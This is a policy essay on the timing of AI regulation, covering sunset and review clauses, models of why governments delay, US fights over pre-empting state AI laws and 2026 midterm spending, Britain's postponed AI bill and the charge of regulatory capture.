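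Both Romano and Coffee can cite the small-company exemption. Romano can point out that Congress took eight years to correct an expensive mistake. Coffee can answer that business hardly needed a sunset clause, since it got relief without one. Later events favour Coffee somewhat. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically came under the strictest post-crisis rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had grown to about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. The looser rules weren't the only cause, but the episode shows that industry can weaken a crisis law that has no expiry date.

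Romano is more persuasive about the quality of laws written in a hurry, and Coffee is more persuasive about who would take part in rewriting them. The renewal of the drug fees doesn't settle their dispute, because the drug companies wanted it and had a large part in negotiating its terms. The bank regulators' ten-year review is probably closer to what Coffee fears, since the regulators were looking for burdens to remove and the well-organised banking industry supplied many of the ideas. A sunset clause seems safest where the people a rule protects are also well organised, or where a lapse would hurt the industry too.

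### What AI rules have now

Most AI rules require only a report. The exceptions are worth comparing because they don't all expire in the same direction.

| Provision | Date | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, reviews under Article 112 | Every year, with longer reviews from 2028 | The Act stays |
| EU compute threshold | "When necessary" | The threshold stays at 10^25 |
| Reports on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Every year | The laws stay |
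| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | July 2027 | The law lapses |
| Colorado's 60-day chance to correct violations | 1 January 2030 | Companies lose the 60 days |

Utah's 2024 AI law, which among other things requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, was originally due to expire on 1 May 2025. Legislators extended it to 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty in the same session. The expiry date made legislators reconsider an early law quickly, as Romano would want, and businesses ended up with lighter duties, as Coffee would expect.

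In Colorado the expiry date applies to a concession to companies, so the law becomes stricter if the legislature does nothing. This largely avoids Coffee's objection, because companies, the organised side, have to win a vote to keep the concession. Legislators could use this approach more widely. For instance, an exemption for small developers or the postponement of a duty could end on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it, while the basic duties continued.

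None of the provisions in the table combines a fixed date with an enforceable duty to decide. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closest, because it would have required new regulations every year. The Commission must update the EU's threshold when necessary but has no deadline, so a government bringing a lawsuit like Sweden's would first have to prove that an update was necessary. If the Act instead required the Commission to decide every two years whether to keep 10^25, and to give its reasons, the government would only have to show that the Commission had missed the deadline.

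An annual decision is realistic for the compute threshold but probably too frequent for the whole Act. EPA and the Federal Communications Commission told GAO that reviews every one or two years left them too little time to gather data or see the effects of the last change. The European Commission's guidance recommends at least three full years of data before an evaluation. A wait that long makes sense for the high-risk duties, because their effects on hiring or lending will take time to appear. Reviewing the compute threshold takes much less evidence, mainly how many models are above it, what tests of those models have found and whether smaller models have become dangerous.

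Collecting even that evidence takes planning, because a scheduled review achieves little if nobody has told the responsible bodies what to record. Two thirds of the completed EU reviews that the Court of Auditors examined acknowledged gaps or other limits in their data. Lewis and colleagues argue that the AI Act should serve at first as a framework for learning which measures work, but they also show that the information will be scattered across many bodies. In Ireland alone, ten bodies supervise the 20 product laws connected to the Act, and nine more protect fundamental rights.

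Reviews can also start after an event instead of on a fixed date. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reviews at fixed intervals from those that follow an event and those that a company arranges as needed. The paper covers voluntary checks on whether a company follows its own safety framework, and its more ambitious options suggest a check every 12 months, but the distinction also works for laws. In the United States, the Transportation Department and the mine safety agency already start a fuller review of a rule once enough people have petitioned to change it or asked to be excused from it.

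The AI Act could do the same with requests from developers who claim that their model poses no systemic risk. If ten providers made this claim within a year, or if a model below the threshold caused a serious incident, the Commission would have, say, six months to decide whether to change the threshold. This would respond faster than a four-year cycle and waste less effort when nothing had changed. It would work badly on its own because companies often know about an incident before the regulator does and would have a reason to describe it as minor. A fixed review date is still useful for years when nobody reports anything.

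## Why governments delay, and who bears the cost

Most scheduled reviews leave a rule as it is, and sometimes that is the right result. A government that doesn't know whether a technology is dangerous may do better to wait for evidence than to adopt an expensive rule that proves unnecessary. But governments also delay because they hope an opponent will give in, or because voters are unlikely to blame them for doing nothing. These delays can look the same from outside, but only waiting for evidence is likely to lead to a better rule.

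### Waiting to learn

Suppose a rule costs 100 and prevents all the harm from a technology, which is dangerous with a probability of 0.3. After a year, everyone will know whether it is dangerous, and if it is, the government will adopt the rule. A government that acts now pays 100 for certain. A government that waits pays nothing if the technology is safe, but if it is dangerous, the country suffers the first year's harm, *D*, and then pays for the rule as well. The expected cost of waiting is

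0.3 × (*D* + 100) = 0.3*D* + 30,

which is less than 100 if *D* is below about 233. Waiting can therefore be cheaper even if a bad first year would do twice as much damage as the rule costs, because there is a 70% chance that the rule would have been wasted.

This limit depends on whose harm the government counts. If half the harm falls on foreigners or others whom the government ignores, it will put the expected cost of waiting at only 0.15*D* + 30, and the limit doubles to about 467. When the harm is between 233 and 467, the government will wait even though acting would be better overall, and it can make this mistake even with good evidence about the technology.

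Changing the other assumptions mostly weakens the case for waiting.

| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if the first year's harm is below |
|---|---|
| None | 233 |
| The government counts only half the harm | 467 |
| The year has only an even chance of settling the question, and the government adopts the rule if it is still unsure | 117 |
| The rule costs 200 if the government adopts it a year late | 133 |
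| The rule costs 20 a year for five years, and the government can repeal it after the first | 67 |

The last row is the most useful for AI because it supports rules that cost little and are easy to repeal. California's disclosure duties are one example, and they also produce some of the evidence a government would be waiting for.

The example also suggests how to tell whether a government is delaying in order to learn. The government should be able to say what evidence it expects and when it will decide.

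### When waiting makes a rule more expensive

A rule can cost more if it comes late, because by then people depend on the technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses rely on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that people can correct cheaply once they discover a mistake.

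AI models whose weights anyone can download are hard to correct in this way. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises evidence to British MPs that developers cannot reliably recall some models after people have copied them widely. A government can still regulate the next model, but it may learn that a released one is dangerous too late to do much about it.

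Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly each sector of the economy should adopt a new technology. Society learns about the risks over time, and sectors that have adopted the technology may find it difficult to go back. The best path is gradual and usually convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so it becomes safer for more sectors to adopt the technology.

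Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. Faster improvement means people lose more by going without the technology, but it also makes a possible disaster worse. Companies will adopt too quickly if they don't bear all the damage themselves. Quartz reports their tentative conclusion that a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors might work best.

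The value of learning can therefore be a reason to slow the technology as well as to delay the rule. Which applies depends on whether the technology or the rule is harder to undo. An unnecessary reporting duty is easy to repeal, but a hospital system that has replaced its staff with software may take years to rebuild. However, we can't learn from Acemoglu and Lensman's model how likely an AI disaster is, and if the risk is low enough, even their cautious path would be fairly fast.

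### Waiting for the other side to give in

Governments sometimes delay even when everyone agrees the existing situation is bad. Economists explain some of these delays as a war of attrition, in which each side would rather settle than wait forever but hopes the other will give in first.

Suppose side *i* loses *c_i* for every month without a settlement and gains *V_i* if the other side concedes. It will be willing to hold out for another month only if the chance of winning that month is worth the cost. In equilibrium the two are equal, so the other side concedes at a monthly rate of *c_i* / *V_i*. Either side may concede first, so the expected delay in months is

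1 / (*c_1*/*V_1* + *c_2*/*V_2*).

If both sides lose 1 a month and would gain 12 by winning, each concedes at a rate of 1/12 a month, and the expected delay is six months. Halving the monthly loss for both sides doubles the expected delay to a year. A dispute can therefore last a long time because it doesn't hurt either side much.

The formula implies, strangely, that a side can become more likely to concede first when its own costs fall. If only side 1's monthly cost falls by half, the expected delay rises to eight months, and side 1 becomes twice as likely as side 2 to concede first, because side 1's cost determines how fast side 2 concedes. The math is correct, but I doubt that many real negotiations work this way.

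Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, get a more plausible answer by assuming that each side knows how much it loses by waiting but not how much its opponent loses. They wanted to explain why countries with large budget deficits put off raising taxes that everyone knows they will need. Each group waits in the hope that another will accept most of the burden. In their model, the group that loses most by waiting concedes first. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that its opponent must be better able to wait than it had hoped, so even groups that lose fairly little eventually give up. A more unequal division of the burden makes the wait longer, because each group gains more if the other concedes first.

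This result fits what happened in Colorado, where legislators reached a deal shortly before the state's AI law was due to take effect, when waiting had become expensive for companies.

A reform can also fail without any strategic waiting, because people don't know whether they will gain from it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how. Suppose a reform would give 5 to each of 51 voters and take 1 from each of the other 49, for a net gain of 255 − 49 = 206. If only 49 of the winners know they will gain, the remaining 51 voters know that two of them will gain 5 and 49 will lose 1. Each of them therefore expects to lose (49 − 10) / 51, or about 0.76, so they vote against the reform and it fails by 51 to 49.

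If someone had imposed the reform anyway, a majority would have voted to keep it after seeing the results. This may help explain why some small companies oppose AI rules. A start-up can't easily tell whether an auditing duty will win it customers who want safe products or just cost it money, so it has reason to prefer the rules it already knows.

### The attempts to block state AI laws

The American dispute over pre-emption has some features of a war of attrition. Most of the technology industry wants one national standard, while many state legislators want to keep their own laws. Neither side has yet secured a federal statute.

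| Date | Attempt | Effect on state laws | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | No state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
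| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Three-year pre-emption | Its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Laws that conflict with a federal scheme would give way | Put out for comment |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | One sponsor is rewriting it |

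Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and its companion article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), describe most of these attempts. The proposals in Congress have narrowed from a ten-year ban on state laws to limits in three areas. Representative Lori Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would narrow them further by making federal law only a minimum.

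Different people wrote each proposal, so the changes from one to the next don't necessarily mean that the industry's side has gradually conceded. Trahan may have changed the terms because her fellow Democrats had just won the House. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

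What each side loses by waiting helps to explain why the dispute has lasted. Supporters of state laws lose little without a federal statute, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in place. Complying with all three costs the largest developers less than it would if the laws differed more. If the model is right, states have made compliance easier for developers, and a federal settlement less urgent, by copying one another's laws.

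The executive order can be understood as an attempt to make it harder for states to hold out. This kind of pressure may have worked in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader in February 2026 to oppose a frontier model bill by a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Opposing the White House probably does more political harm to Republican legislators than to Democrats, so Republican states giving in sooner would fit Alesina and Drazen's model, but one bill is little evidence that they do.

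Supporters of a single standard also have reasonable arguments. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in which Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. He also warned that small businesses might withdraw from states with difficult rules. CCIA's chief economist estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it deserves little weight.

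The length of a freeze matters too. Fiefia objected to the proposed three-year pre-emption because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state legislators had signed a letter against it in June. A temporary freeze would be easier to defend if Congress adopted strong federal duties at the same time. Without those duties, the freeze would stop states from responding to new evidence and from trying different approaches that the country could learn from.

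Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A federal minimum might satisfy both sides if it were strict enough that states saw little need to go further. Otherwise, companies would still face much of the variation between states that they want Congress to remove.

### What voters reward

Elections give politicians another reason to delay. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

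Flood prevention is at a political disadvantage to relief because voters can see a relief payment but not the damage that was prevented. A rule that prevents an AI accident has the same disadvantage. The comparison is imperfect because relief gives voters money directly, while an AI law passed after an accident usually doesn't. But it helps explain why politicians might prefer a visible response to an accident over a cheaper rule beforehand.

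The cost of a rule is also easier to see than its benefit, and it often falls on fewer people. Suppose a rule costs five developers $20 million each and saves 100 million people $2 each. The rule has a net benefit of $100 million, but each developer has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone else has reason to write a letter. Olson made this point about small groups, and John Coffee applied it to banking. The political scientist James Q. Wilson added in 1980 that such rules can still pass if someone takes up the cause of the unorganised majority. Scott Wiener did this on frontier models in California, and Megan Garcia did it on chatbots.

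Politicians also try to avoid blame. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters notice losses more than equal gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about claiming credit. People know whom to blame when a legislator's rule makes a popular product disappear, but if no rule exists and a chatbot harms someone, they will probably blame the company first. Calling for a review or a voluntary agreement is therefore often safer than voting for or against a rule.

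An accident can change this calculation because once people know about a danger, opponents can criticise inaction too. The desire to avoid criticism can also work against industry. Few of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium would have wanted to explain to worried parents why their state could not regulate AI for ten years, and some may have joined the majority only once the outcome was clear.

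### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

In American AI politics, wealthy groups paid for campaigns on both sides through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The standard picture of organised companies facing an unorganised public therefore doesn't fully apply.

Leading the Future, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light national rules. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit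 on the condition that the money not go towards elections.

Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million on that contest, 42% of their total spending on primaries. If the aim was to frighten other legislators, it may have worked on some, but the fight also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected.

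Both networks spent less on candidates in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. This makes their results hard to interpret. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won without its help. It lost most of its risky races, including one in South Carolina where allied groups spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator.

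Campaign spending also didn't guarantee that politicians would agree with donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Several sponsors of state AI bills also won elections. Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's law. In Utah, Fiefia won his Senate primary by 69.5% to 30.5% four months after the White House helped stop his bill.

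On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This suggests voters can care about a technology before it causes a catastrophe, so I am somewhat less pessimistic than I would be from Healy and Malhotra's result alone.

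However, the poll question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their local effects. A voter angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on audits of frontier models. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, interpret the result as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors, but they also mention strong national trends in the Democrats' favour. The election therefore gives Congress a reason to act on AI but little guidance on which rules to adopt.

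It also leaves ways to block a bill. The Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes". President Trump can also veto any bill that passes.

Donors who only want to prevent new federal requirements can therefore succeed by persuading a minority. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state laws, which takes a House majority, 60 senators and the president's support. If Congress does nothing, companies avoid a federal law but still face state laws, and states may pass more. After the election, Democrats will have full control of six more state governments.

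### Britain's promised AI bill

Britain's delay has less to do with blocking votes, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills. Labour won such a majority in July 2024, and observers expected it to soon introduce a bill requiring AI companies to submit models for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute. By early December 2026, 29 months after the election, it had still not introduced one.

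Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes repeated delays to fears of a backlash from the new Trump administration. It also cites two sources quoted in the *Guardian*, who gave conflicting accounts. One said there were still no firm proposals, while the other said ministers had a bill ready before Christmas 2024 but hesitated because it could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In March 2025, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, warned that the delay might reflect a wish to align with the United States (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*).

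Lewis Silkin (2025) reported in July that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put the bill off until the next parliamentary session, which was likely to begin in May 2026. That session began without a commitment to legislate. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

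Britain had a reason to wait, because a strict law might have made AI companies less cooperative with its AI Security Institute. The institute is one of the best places in the world to learn about the risks, and companies have often given it early access to their models voluntarily. But if the government was mainly waiting to learn, it could have told Parliament what it wanted the institute to find out and when ministers would decide. Nobody can say that the government is late when it has only promised to act "wherever necessary". The EU's duty to update its compute threshold "when necessary" has the same weakness.

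The institute also depends on companies' goodwill for some of what it learns. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will give access to unreleased models or disclose incidents. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards and calls for a bill in the next session and a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training or stop a release.

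Less than two weeks later, a cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers had probably used AI tools. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles that he wants other countries to accept at the G20 summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not mention an AI bill. The government will instead strengthen an existing cybersecurity bill, amending it to include a promise to review whether the bill should cover government services.

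Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credit the attack and a letter from the institute with finally getting Burnham's attention. This is roughly what we would expect from Healy and Malhotra's findings, although the government had also put another £500 million towards testing AI and improving defences. International principles are attractive partly because they avoid the problem that delayed the bill. If every large country adopts the same rules, Britain doesn't have to fear that companies will leave. But the United States is unlikely to agree soon, since Trump has dismissed the need for such guardrails, so a government that waits for a global agreement could wait for years.

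### Who pays for delay and for haste

Delay and haste harm many of the same people, but in different ways.

| Group | If a rule comes too late | If a rule comes too early or is poorly designed |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratories | Careful companies lose sales to careless ones, and one company's accident damages trust in all of them | They pay for compliance and release products later |
| Small firms | They can't tell which duties to plan for | Compliance takes a larger share of their revenue |
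| Users | Unsafe products harm them, and they may struggle to get compensation | They pay more, or useful products never reach them |
| Third parties | They suffer from systems they never chose to use | A rule aimed at the wrong danger gives them false reassurance |
| Future people | They inherit damage or dependence that is hard to reverse | They inherit a poorer economy and slower scientific progress |

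Large laboratories can best protect themselves in either case, since they can hire lawyers and talk directly to ministers. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his statement. Small firms have less influence and suffer most from uncertainty, because a wasted investment in compliance can use up much of their budget. A fairly strict rule with a reliable date may suit them better than a lenient one that keeps changing.

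Third parties are probably the easiest group for governments to overlook. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's tests, and people who rely on benefits did not choose the software that may have helped attack the department that pays them. Third parties can't switch to a safer product, as users sometimes can, so competition between companies does little to protect them. If a government consults only developers and their customers, it will tend to wait too long, as in the example where it counts half the harm.

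Future people can't vote or lobby, but stricter rules now wouldn't always be in their interest. The committee calculates that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and people born later would share in that growth. Acemoglu and Lensman's approach suggests comparing how reversible the harms are. An economy can often catch up after a few slow years, but it may never recover from a loss of control over very capable systems. Caution can also cause irreversible harm, though, because people die when medical research slows.

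### The charge that large firms want rules to shut out rivals

Some critics say large laboratories support regulation because it keeps smaller competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Critics made this complaint about OpenAI after its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licences for powerful models at a Senate hearing in May 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would favour it.

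Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. A $2 million audit is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 4% for one that brings in $50 million. A large company can even gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its rivals more. Licensing is especially risky because a new company can't enter the market until officials approve it, and established companies can lobby those officials.

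The charge fits the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois less well. Their heaviest duties apply only above a revenue limit, so a small competitor avoids most of the cost. OpenAI is one of the largest developers, yet its president paid for a campaign against strict rules, which is also hard to reconcile with the charge. Andreessen Horowitz's support for the same campaign is easier to reconcile, because the firm invests in many start-ups that could one day grow past the revenue limit.

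Delay can also protect established companies. The EU exempts high-risk systems already on sale, which gives their makers an advantage over later competitors, and the postponement lets more products qualify for the exemption.

A company may think a rule is necessary and also expect to profit from it, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is good. Legislators can learn more by asking what a small competitor would have to pay, whether anyone could refuse it permission to enter the market, and whether the companies asking for the rule would have to change anything they do now.
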